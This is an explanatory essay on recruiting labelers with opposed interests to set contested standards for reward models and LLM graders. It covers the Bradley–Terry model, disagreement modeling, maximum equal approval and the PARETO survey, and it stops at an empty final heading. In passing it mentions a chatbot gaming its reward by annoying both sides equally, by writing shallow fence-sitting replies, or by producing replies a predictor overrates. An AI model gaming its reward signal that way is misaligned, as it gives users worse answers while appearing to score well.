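# Recruiting labelers with opposed interests to set the standard for AI evaluator models

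## How labels become an evaluator's standard

During training, a chatbot produces far more answers than people could read, so the developer uses a second model, called an evaluator model, to score each one. Some evaluator models are reward models, which learn from human comparisons or ratings and whose scores are used to train another model. Others are automated graders (or LLM judges), language models that score outputs using a rubric, a written list of criteria.

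Some tasks, such as arithmetic, have a standard that nobody disputes. But developers also want scores for political fairness and toxicity, and informed people apply those terms differently because their values or interests differ. Such criteria are contested standards. When a standard is contested, the people who supply the ratings (known as labelers, annotators or raters) partly decide what it is, and so does whoever hires them. This has led to the idea of deliberately recruiting labelers from sides that want different outcomes, and to a dispute over how to handle their disagreements.

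### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT model. About 40 contract labelers ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI then modified a language model to output a single number instead of text, and trained it to give the higher number to the response in each pair that the labeler had preferred.

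The link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that a labeler prefers A at

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted chance that a labeler chooses A over B depends only on the gap between the two options' scores. With equal scores, each option has a 50% chance. A gap of 1.1 gives the higher-scored option a 75% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 100 people label one pair and 60 choose A, the best fit is a gap of about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 60/40), for which the formula predicts 60%.

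After that, the labelers are no longer involved. The chatbot writes a response, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A developer can also use the scores to compare finished systems.

The result therefore depended heavily on those 40 people, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged. The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. To save money, they had only one person label most comparisons. To check whether the result carried over to other labelers, they trained reward models on four-fifths of the team. These models predicted the remaining fifth's choices with 69.6%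 accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. This suggests that the result carries over to similar labelers. But the whole team had passed a screening that favored candidates who agreed with the researchers, so the check provides little evidence about labelers who want opposite things.

Automated graders take their standard from a document. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is a good example for a contested standard. Anthropic assembled 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair asking for help from two opposed political positions. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated the paired replies for even-handedness, for acknowledgment of opposing views and for refusals. When OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample by the same rubric, it matched Sonnet's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human raters in a similar exercise matched each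 other only 85% of the time. I.e. two models apply one rubric more uniformly than people do, which is useful, but two graders can agree perfectly on a slanted rubric. Anthropic itself grants that there is no agreed definition of political bias. (A month earlier OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had offered an operational definition of its own.)

More recent systems use a model to write even the rubric. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes the typical design, in which one component proposes criteria for a given instruction and another judges responses against them. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a growing shift from fixed rubrics to generated ones. For political values, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits rubric-based reward models to a language model's preference rankings. People still choose the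 standard in all of these systems, but they now do so by writing the rubric or picking the model that writes it.

### What a 60–40 split can hide

Suppose 100 labelers compare two answers about gun control, and 60 of them say answer A is fairer. This split could arise in different ways. Sixty people might firmly favor A and 40 firmly favor B, and all of them would choose the same way tomorrow. Alternatively, all 100 might find the answers nearly equal but lean slightly toward A, so that each would pick it six times in ten. Or 20 people might prefer A while the other 80 have no preference and choose at random because the form requires an answer. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.41 in all three cases, although only the first is a lasting disagreement.

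The formula doesn't distinguish between these explanations. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives it by assuming that each labeler chooses with complete certainty but has a personal bias, so the only randomness is in which labeler is asked. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous either/or choices reveal only the average preference. Neither a better model nor more labels of this kind can therefore show how much of the split is lasting disagreement and how much is hidden indifference.

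Asking each labeler the same question twice helps distinguish lasting disagreement from indifference. If labelers hold firm, opposing views, two of them might disagree 48% of the time, though none ever contradicts their own earlier answer. If they are indifferent, both rates could be 48%. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between the two rates is exactly half the persistent disagreement, which they define as the variance across labelers in their average answers (scoring A as +1 and B as −1). Indifference needs a separate fix, an option to abstain. Their experiments use only synthetic data, and the proof assumes that a labeler's second answer is independent of the first once you know that labeler's leaning. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make indifference look like lasting disagreement.

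Recording which side each labeler comes from would also reveal the split, if labelers' choices tend to follow their side. This is a modest argument for recruiting opposed labelers, and it holds however their labels are later used.

A comparison also doesn't record how strongly a labeler feels. If 60 people slightly prefer response A and 40 strongly dislike it, the count is still 60–40. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states the general result that when users differ, no one can learn their average reward from anonymous preferences.

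*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labeled each pair, and found real divergence in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Reward models favored one response on those pairs about as decisively as on pairs where people agreed. One cause is that developers usually take a majority vote before training, so a 60–40 split is recorded as a plain win for one response. But training on every individual label did not fix the problem. A lot of disagreement is noise, though. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, and that even labelers who understood the task similarly and tried to be consistent often disagreed.

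### Evidence, preference or vote

When a labeler marks answer A about an immigration bill as fairer than answer B, the label might be evidence of a fact, for instance that B leaves out one of the bill's main provisions. It might instead be a report of the labeler's own preference, or a vote on what should count as fair from now on.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives a philosophical account that divides the labeler's role slightly differently. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure described above.) Under "evidence", labels provide information about both facts and a community's preferences. Under "authority", a label gives the developer a reason to act because of who the labeler is, much as a ballot does. Under "extension", labelers stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, and the designers may overrule them at will. Coyne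 classifies InstructGPT as extension. Recruiting labelers with opposed interests would be pointless in that role, because a stand-in is supposed to judge as the designer would.

If labels are evidence about a fact, recruiting labelers with opposed interests is useful only if it makes the labels more accurate. Partisans may spot omissions that hurt their own side, and people exposed to a harm may foresee it better than outsiders do, which is why Coyne thinks diversity matters more here than proportional representation. But averaging the labels of two people with opposing biases gives an accurate result only if those biases happen to be equal in size, and if someone reliable and neutral is available, it seems simpler to ask them.

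When labels report preferences, the developer needs something more like a poll, because the aim is to learn how opinion is distributed. A panel split evenly between two camps misrepresents a public that divides 80–20 or mostly sits in the middle. Deliberately recruiting from both sides can still make sense, since it yields enough labels from the smaller camp to measure its views properly, but the developer then has to weight the answers to match each camp's share of the public.

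The case for opposed labelers is strongest when a label is a vote. People who will live under a standard have some claim to a say in it, and each side has little reason to accept a standard the other wrote alone. But having opposed interests doesn't give labelers the right to decide. On Coyne's account, their authority comes from being a random or representative sample, together with the developer's consent to be bound by them, and a panel of hand-picked opponents is not such a sample. A defender could reply that parties to a dispute often settle it through people they have chosen themselves, and that the parties' consent gives those people the authority that sampling provides elsewhere. I find that plausible when a dispute has two organized sides, but much less so when most of the people affected belong to neither.

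Coyne would treat political controversy as a matter for authority and offensiveness as a matter of community preference, so evaluators of fairness and toxicity might need different labelers. Labeling instructions rarely specify which reading applies, and their wording changes the answers. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment by Balagopalan and others in which people judged, for example, outfits against a description. When the researchers presented the description as a dress code, people were less likely to report a violation than to report the features that the code prohibited.

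### Interests, opinions and demographics

"Opposed" is also ambiguous. If labelers are judging an answer about rent control, a landlord and a tenant have opposed interests, because one gains and the other loses if the public adopts a particular view. Two economists who own no property but disagree about the policy have opposed opinions. A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old differ demographically, but may not differ in any other way that matters here.

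Most studies measure opinions or demographics, and demographics are a rough guide to how people label. Fleisig and colleagues review work on hate speech in which race, but not gender or education, helped predict people's labels, and social media use and views on whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal. In Sirotkina's *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults, the social and political lines along which people split also changed from image to image.

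Fleisig and colleagues point out that a model's decisions affect some people more than others, and that averaging their labels ignores this. People with a stake in those decisions also have a motive to slant their labels, which people who only differ in opinion may not have. Applying findings about Democrats and Republicans, or about men and women, to landlords and tenants therefore calls for some caution.

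### Whose opinions existing reward models match

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle had each model score every answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 relatively well, but matched some religious groups and people at the political extremes less well. The models differed a lot in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Prompts that told a model to answer as a member of a given group barely changed the match.

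I would not rely heavily on the ranking, because the poor match with the extremes may partly reflect the method. A reward model that scores all the answers about equally will produce nearly even percentages, which are closest to those of whichever group is most internally divided. Elle also collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines more recent models and finds that the leading open models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but favor gender and occupational stereotypes. It also finds that a better benchmark rank does not predict less gender and occupational stereotyping.

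One also can't infer the labelers' views directly from such results, because labels are not the only source of a reward model's standard. Each reward model starts as an ordinary language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the two scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, so even a perfectly balanced panel of labelers could produce a biased evaluator.

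People who accept all this still disagree about whom to hire and how to use the labels. Some would recruit labelers from opposing sides and reward only what both sides accept. Others would keep the disagreement in the model, so that it predicts how different people would judge an output instead of giving one verdict for everyone. Those with a more traditional view would have impartial experts label outputs using written rules. Still others would recruit opponents but have them argue the case with each other before anyone labels.

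## The case for recruiting opposing sides and rewarding what both accept

Supporters of recruiting opposed labelers see political neutrality as a way to keep the trust of people on every side. A chatbot that answers political questions for people of all persuasions is much like a mediator, who is useful in a conflict only as long as both sides trust him. On this view, the opposing sides should judge neutrality, because only they can say whether an answer has kept their trust. An answer about abortion fails if one side reads it and stops using the chatbot, even if an expert considers the answer scrupulously fair.

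Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, developed the idea in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He cites an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and others had people discuss politics with several language models. People of all political orientations became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The shift reached two percentage points, more than Donald Trump's eventual margin in the popular vote. Stray thinks good arguments ought to change people's minds, so he doesn't treat the shift as proof of bias. But he thinks developers need a way to tell fair persuasion from manipulation, and that the obvious methods fail.

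A developer could train a chatbot until talking to it no longer changed anyone's vote, but that chatbot would have to hide or argue against any fact that might change a user's mind, including facts the user would want to know. The developer could instead ask labelers whether an answer is objective, but an answer containing only true statements can still mislead by leaving out facts or stressing the wrong ones, and people who disagree about politics also disagree about which facts matter most.

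Stray turns instead to people who handle disputes as part of their work. Wikipedia's neutrality policy tells editors to describe a dispute so that all the major participants can agree that the text presents their own views accurately, even if they still disagree with each other. Some professional mediators call themselves "multi-partial", meaning that they favor everyone equally. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly says in *Neutral intermediary* that it talks to everyone, doesn't divide them into good and bad, and can act only if the parties agree. Stray argues that the people on both sides deserve equal respect, whether or not their views are equally good, and that a faction shut out of normal politics may turn against it.

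Research on mediation supports the argument only in part. *Redefining the neutral intermediary role* (Stöcklin, 2024) examines the Red Cross's work in Yemen and reports that neutrality faces serious practical difficulties in present-day wars. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) gives a reason to doubt neutral mediators. In its game-theoretic model, a mediator can prevent a war by warning one side that its opponent really will fight, but only if that side believes the warning. A mediator who has no stake in the dispute and just wants peace has a strong incentive to give the warning even when it is false (Kydd, in a draft quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Which side are you on?*, 2002). The parties therefore have reason not to believe it.

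An AI company is in a similar position, because it wants customers on both sides and will call its answers balanced whether they are or not. This seems to strengthen the case for opposed labelers, since if Kydd is right, the judges to worry about are those who belong to neither side. A gun owner has little reason to believe a company's assurance that its answer on gun control is fair, but more reason to believe other gun owners who read the answer and had no complaint.

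A developer could also avoid the problem by giving each side its own chatbot. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, sees some appeal in that. He told Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, that people would have a choice and no company would dictate values to everyone, though users might then hear only what they already believe. Stray adds that any widely used system still needs a default for questions its designers never thought about. When researchers asked language models which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, the answer depended on whether they asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

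Separate chatbots might also drift further apart as each learns from its own users. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) studies this with artificial feedback based on the survey answers of Democrats and Republicans. The researchers fine-tuned models on the 500 training questions that divided the parties most and tested them on 160 others. Since no real users gave the feedback, the results are evidence about what sorting could do, but not about how far people will sort themselves.

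### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes that a chatbot should by default answer a controversial question with the reply of maximum equal approval, meaning that the same percentage of each side approves of it and that percentage is as high as possible. People count as approving if they say in a survey that the reply fairly represents their view alongside other views, even if they disagree with it or would have written it differently.

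Stray illustrates this with the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. A small Llama model gave him three answers. One concluded that it was not, another that it might be, and the third set out the arguments on both sides. He expects the third to win but did not survey anyone. He also concedes that on a question this bitter, the best reply might get only 20% approval from each side. People with strong views tend to see even careful, balanced coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect.

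In May 2026 Stray's group at the University of California, Berkeley published a formal version of the definition together with a large test of it, the PARETO study. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval scores for a reply y to a prompt x. A reply is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other reply would raise one side's score without lowering the other's. The reply of maximum equal approval is then

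y* = the reply y in P(x) that minimizes f(s₁(x, y), s₂(x, y))

where f measures imbalance, for example as the absolute difference |s₁ − s₂|.

Suppose a developer has four candidate replies. A one-sided reply scores 0.80 with the first side and 0.30 with the second, a reply that leans slightly scores 0.70 and 0.55, an even-handed one scores 0.65 and 0.63, and a refusal to discuss the subject scores 0.20 with both. The developer first discards the refusal, despite its equal scores, because both sides prefer the even-handed reply, which means the refusal isn't on the frontier. None of the other three beats another with both sides, so the developer compares their imbalances, and the even-handed reply has the smallest gap.

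This is why a reply that both sides dislike equally does not count as neutral. OpenAI takes a similar view for a different reason, since its definition lists refusing a political question without a valid reason as one of five kinds of bias. Under maximum equal approval, though, a refusal loses only because people prefer another reply. If both sides disliked every substantive reply to a question more than a refusal, the refusal would win. The PARETO study tested no refusals, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

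The choice of f shouldn't matter in theory. Small changes of wording can shift approval a little in either direction, so the frontier should be close to a continuous curve, running from replies the first side likes better to replies the second side likes better. It must cross the line s₁ = s₂ somewhere, and it can't cross twice, because both sides would then prefer the higher point to the lower one. Other reasonable measures of imbalance, such as the ratio of the two scores, give the same point.

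With only a few replies to choose from, the selection rule can matter. Suppose one reply scores 0.50 with one side and 0.52 with the other, while a second scores 0.90 and 0.51. Both are on the frontier, and choosing the smallest difference between scores selects the first, even though the second would please one side far more and the other only slightly less. A rule that maximizes the lower of the two scores would select the second.

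Someone also has to decide who the sides are. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and he thinks three to five groups may be the most that anyone can survey in practice. He warns that an adversary could make a position look more popular than it is, for instance by planting text in a model's training data. X's Community Notes, which adds notes to posts when raters who usually disagree both find them helpful, infers the sides from people's past ratings. The 2026 version suggests a method called proportionally representative clustering. If a developer wants four positions from a survey of 1,000 people, the method guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least 250, regardless of the view's merits.

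A more basic objection is that real opponents often have unequal power, so treating them equally preserves the stronger side's advantage. Stray's group gives three answers. Less powerful groups are often minorities, and rewarding equal approval from both sides gives a minority more weight than its numbers would. Favoring one side, even the weaker one, would drive the other away, which defeats the purpose of recruiting both. And people often disagree about which side has more power.

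The first answer doesn't always hold. Tenants usually outnumber landlords, so a rule that gives each group half the say over a response about rent control gives each landlord more say than each tenant. The second answer is stronger, but it is about keeping an audience, and people who think fairness requires siding with the weaker party have no reason to accept it.

### The PARETO study

The researchers chose 20 divisive issues in American politics, including abortion, gun control, deportation, school vouchers and the minimum wage. For each issue they collected ten prompts, two at each of five levels from strongly for to strongly against. They took nearly all 200 prompts from Reddit, with light editing, because they wanted the slanted and irritable questions people really ask. In one, a user asks how raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour benefits anyone.

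Each prompt received eight replies, 1,600 in total. Five were the default replies of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 also wrote a reply arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced reply. The balanced reply condensed the two one-sided replies into paragraphs of equal length, between a short opening that acknowledged both views and a closing that described the trade-offs. Half of the balanced replies on each issue put the case for the policy first. All replies were limited to about 150 words.

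The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They aimed for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates, and had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. Each participant gave a position on four randomly chosen issues. For each issue, they then read a prompt with one reply and rated their agreement with seven statements, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", rated from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

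A participant's position on the issue determined their side, regardless of their party or ideology. Most participants took the liberal position on some of their four issues and the conservative position on others, and opinions on labor unions and the death penalty only loosely followed the usual left–right division. A developer who recruited labelers by party would therefore put quite a few of them on the wrong side of some issues.

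The table gives average approval over the 20 issues. The second-to-last column counts the issues on which each kind of reply was on the frontier among the eight tested. The last column counts the issues on which it was the reply of maximum equal approval.

| Reply | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
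| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

The balanced reply won on 12 of the 20 issues, and that count stayed the same when the researchers measured imbalance by the ratio of the scores or by the lower score. On every issue, at least one kind of reply scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, the best reply reached 0.70 with both.

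Grok's default replies show why equal scores from both sides are not enough. Liberals and conservatives gave them almost the same average score, but both sides scored the balanced replies clearly higher. The near-equality also comes partly from averaging across issues, because Grok's replies did better with liberals on some, such as abortion, and better with conservatives on others, such as deportation. The other four models' default replies did better with liberals on average, though not on every issue. All the default replies answered a plain request that didn't ask for balance, so the gap between them and the balanced replies reflects the models' default behavior more than their ability.

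Both conservatives and liberals rated balanced replies only slightly lower than replies that argued their own side. Conservatives gave balanced replies 0.68 and replies on their side 0.74, while liberals gave 0.69 and 0.75, a drop of under 10% for each group. Ratings of fairness fell by no more than 2% on average. Each participant saw only one reply per issue, so these figures compare different people and don't show what someone would do if offered a balanced chatbot and one that takes their side, side by side.

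On a few issues the cost was much higher. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. The balanced replies gave each side one paragraph, and the researchers conclude that these people objected to the inclusion of the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Maximum equal approval has little to offer someone who feels that way, unless the reply leaves out the opponents and so loses them instead. (The participant may of course be right, which is the problem of false balance.)

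If the five options on the scale are evenly spaced, 0.5 stands for "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 for "agree", so a score of 0.68 means that the average participant was a little short of agreeing, not that 68% of people approved. Averaged over all seven statements, 42% of the reviews of balanced replies scored at least 0.75, 4% scored 0.25 or less, and more than half fell in between. Replies that argued flatly against a participant's own position still got 0.47 or 0.48, close to the midpoint. Either Americans are more tolerant of opposing arguments than people think, or paid participants tend to be polite and give middling scores to anything well written. The second possibility would make it easier for a reply to look acceptable to both sides.

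The participants' comments suggest that they liked the balanced replies for the intended reason. Among people who gave high scores, 66% of those who read a balanced reply mentioned its even-handed presentation, compared with 29% of those who read a default reply. Those who read a balanced reply mentioned clarity less often, 72% against 82%. Agreement with the statements about trusting the AI and using it again also correlated strongly with approval, as the argument from trust requires. But participants answered all the statements on the same screen or the next, after reading a single reply, so this is evidence about first impressions. A 12-minute survey can't establish whether trust lasts through months of use or a political scandal.

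The sample is also narrow. All participants were Americans on Prolific, most were women, and their average age was 40. The researchers picked the issues by hand, gave each exactly two sides, and chose questions about values rather than facts. They expect people would object to misleading arguments from opponents, so maximum equal approval would favor accuracy too, but they leave that for later work. The participants had opposing opinions but no opposing interests, since none of them stood to gain or lose from how the replies scored.

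### Seeing no slant

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had already asked Americans of both parties to judge chatbots, but on a different question. They showed 10,007 people anonymized replies from 24 language models on 30 political topics. The participants compared replies in pairs and judged their partisan slant, producing 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

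Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. According to Harrison, both parties saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the replies to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats saw it in seven companies' models. Participants rated OpenAI's models as four times as slanted as Google's, whose ratings were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Hall describes a newer round, from late summer 2025, in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. Participants in that round rated Grok the furthest left of the major models, and Gemini was the only one they did not rate as noticeably left-leaning.

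This is good evidence for one part of the case for opposed labelers. Democrats often recognized a slant in their own favor, which suggests that their ratings reflected the answers and not just their own partisanship. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they saw them as unslanted. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

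But both sides can dislike a reply that is rated as having no slant. The researchers score a model's slant by averaging people's judgments, so if 100 Republicans think a reply leans left and 100 Democrats think it leans equally far right, the average is zero even though everyone is unhappy with the reply. A vague reply can also be rated as having no slant because it has hardly any content. A reader may also approve of a reply that she thinks leans slightly to the other side, because it stated her own view well. The approval score in the PARETO study separates these cases, since both sides give low scores when both are dissatisfied.

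The two studies can therefore rank the same company's models differently. In 2025 people saw Google's models as about neutral, while in the PARETO study Gemini's default replies got 0.62 from the conservative side and 0.69 from the liberal side. Grok was the most left-leaning in Hall's newer round, but in the PARETO study it got roughly equal approval from both sides on average. The studies also used different model versions, prompts and definitions of the sides, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the question.

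Hall treats perceived slant as one measure among several. He told Harrison that a reply can be wrong even if it seems neutral, or right even if it seems biased, and that a strictly neutral stance may favor the status quo. His example in Free Systems is a Gemini reply from February 2024 that declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's meme tweets had harmed society more.

### From surveys to an evaluator model

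Both studies measured chatbots, and neither produced an evaluator model. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an evaluator trained on either dataset or an independent replication of the PARETO study. The evidence so far shows that people on opposing sides can approve of the same reply, but not that a model can learn to recognize such replies.

Stray suggests a reward model that predicts each side's approval separately. Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each reply, but the formal definition chooses from a set of replies. The lower of the two predicted approval scores would work better as that number than the imbalance |s₁ − s₂|. On a continuous frontier, the lower score is highest exactly where the two scores are equal, and a chatbot can raise it only by pleasing the less satisfied side. The imbalance can't be used because a chatbot could get a perfect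 score by annoying both sides equally.

The PARETO data might have too few reviews per reply for this purpose. About 29,700 reviews of 1,600 replies come to fewer than 19 per reply, or perhaps nine from each side. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of nine ratings has a standard error of about 0.1, which is larger than most of the differences between the default replies in the table. Averages over whole issues are far more reliable. A model would have to learn from patterns across many replies, and it would need testing on issues that were not in its training data.

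Opinions differ on whether today's language models could stand in for the two sides. Stray is optimistic because models have been good at imitating people's political judgments. The PARETO researchers suggest building simulated survey participants and checking them against the real ones. Hall told Harrison in May 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately, and he reports in Free Systems that language models' ratings of slant often differ from those of real Americans. That finding concerns models asked to judge slant for themselves, and a model trained on thousands of ratings from each side could well do better.

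Developers can also train for balance without asking either side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) has a language model grade each chatbot reply by comparing it with a left-wing and a right-wing reference reply and scoring it from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. The grader also scores helpfulness separately, to stop the chatbot from earning a good balance score with shallow or fence-sitting replies. This is a different remedy for the problem of the equally disliked refusal. The method is much cheaper than a survey, but the reference replies and the grader determine where the middle is, and neither liberals nor conservatives have accepted that midpoint.

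That matters if the purpose is trust. Hall compares companies that rate their own models' bias to students who grade their own exams, and a company that rates its chatbot with its own simulation of conservatives would be open to the same complaint. Training a chatbot against a predictor would also tend to produce replies that the predictor overrates. Hall thinks large surveys are too expensive to run regularly, and suggests that companies could periodically survey small groups of users and train models on their answers. Building trust would require fresh surveys anyway, because a conservative has much less reason to trust an answer that conservatives are predicted to approve of than one that actual conservatives have approved.

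## The case for keeping disagreement in the model

Stray's proposal works best when a chatbot can write a reply that both sides approve of. A content moderator usually cannot satisfy both sides, because a comment that some readers find toxic and others find harmless either stays up or comes down. Perspectivists think developers should treat this kind of disagreement as information about the item and the people affected by the verdict, rather than as a fault to remove before training. They want the evaluator model to predict how different people would judge an output. Whose judgment prevails would be decided only afterwards, where others can see and challenge the decision.

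### Against the gold label

Machine learning researchers call the majority vote or average of the labels the "gold" label, and they usually treat it as the truth. A labeler who often disagrees with it then looks careless or biased. Fleisig and colleagues think this confuses two meanings of "bias". In statistics, a labeler is biased if her labels are far from the true value, and the researchers have used the average as the true value. In ordinary English, a biased person is prejudiced. If a comment mocks a small community, a labeler from that community may notice an insult that everyone else misses. The average label will then be wrong, and hers will be far from it.

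Testing against gold labels also overstates a model's performance. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.73 once the test took account of people outside the majority. A better classifier of the same kind wouldn't close that gap, because a single verdict can't match the views of people who disagree with each other.

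Keeping disagreement in the model doesn't require keeping every label. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which might reasonably be labeled "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". Developers therefore have to decide which disagreements are acceptable, and most don't state their decision. The decision is especially awkward for toxicity or hate speech, because people are partly arguing about which opinions are acceptable.

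### In the data and in the model

A developer can keep disagreement in the data without keeping it in the model. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) use the term "weak perspectivism" for collecting many labels for each item and combining them into one before training. The extra labels make the combined label more reliable, and if the researchers publish them, other people can combine them differently. But the model still gives one verdict. Under strong perspectivism, researchers keep all the labels through training and testing.

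Training on every individual label isn't enough to preserve disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues found with reward models. Gordon and colleagues explain that a model that can give only one score per item makes the fewest errors by matching the largest group of labelers. The model's output therefore has to change too. One option is to predict a soft label, a distribution such as 60% toxic and 40% not toxic, and some reward models now predict distributions of preference in a similar way. A soft label shows how many people disagree but not who they are. To learn whether the 40% are mostly conservatives, or mostly the people the comment is about, a developer needs a model that predicts the labels of particular people or groups.

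Fleisig and colleagues give advice for each stage of the work. Before labeling starts, developers should say which disagreements they will accept. They should recruit extra people from groups that would otherwise be too small to influence the dataset. They should also limit how many items one person labels, because a handful of prolific workers can dominate the labels. Labelers should know what their labels are for and be able to answer "unsure". When testing the model, developers should compare its predictions with individual labels or with the whole distribution of labels.

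Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge several remaining difficulties. A developer who no longer treats dissent as error needs another way to catch labelers who click at random. Control items with indisputable answers help, as does checking whether labelers give the same answer when an item is repeated, but a labeler could pass both checks and still be careless about the hard cases. Most perspectivist researchers still test their models against majority labels because there is no accepted alternative. Members of small groups would also have to do more labeling and give up more privacy, perhaps without getting a better service in return.

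Cost is another obstacle. Cabitza and colleagues suggest using at least 12 labelers for a yes-or-no question to get statistically significant majorities, whereas OpenAI had one person label most of InstructGPT's comparisons.

Fleisig and colleagues argue that even if each user had a personal model, the developer would still have to decide when personalization is appropriate. Someone who believes a piece of misinformation, for example, might well prefer a model that agrees with it.

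### One output per labeler

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, showed how to predict each labeler's labels separately without training a whole model for each person. Their system uses a shared encoder, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Each labeler has a small output layer, called a head, that predicts that person's label from those numbers.

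Suppose labelers 4 and 17 have both read a post, and only labeler 17 called it hateful. Training adjusts labeler 4's head toward "not hateful", labeler 17's head toward "hateful", and the shared encoder in response to both labels. The heads of people who never saw the post don't change. The heads share an encoder because one person labels far too few posts to train a language model alone. To get a single verdict, the developer takes a majority vote of the heads' predictions after training, instead of a majority vote of the labels before it.

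On tasks involving hate speech and emotions, the multi-head model did at least as well as one trained on majority labels, even though the test was to predict the majority label. In one comparison it scored 59.5 against 57.3 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses. Training took little extra time. The spread among the heads' predictions also tracked people's disagreements better than standard measures of model uncertainty did, so a developer could use it to pick out items for human review.

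Giving each labeler a separate head in the model becomes unwieldy when there are thousands of labelers and most have labeled only a few items. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping labelers who tend to agree and modeling each group. In its tests, this approach beat both majority voting and modeling each labeler individually. Grouping by agreement would also let a developer identify opposing sides without asking labelers about their politics, much as Community Notes does.

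### Jury learning

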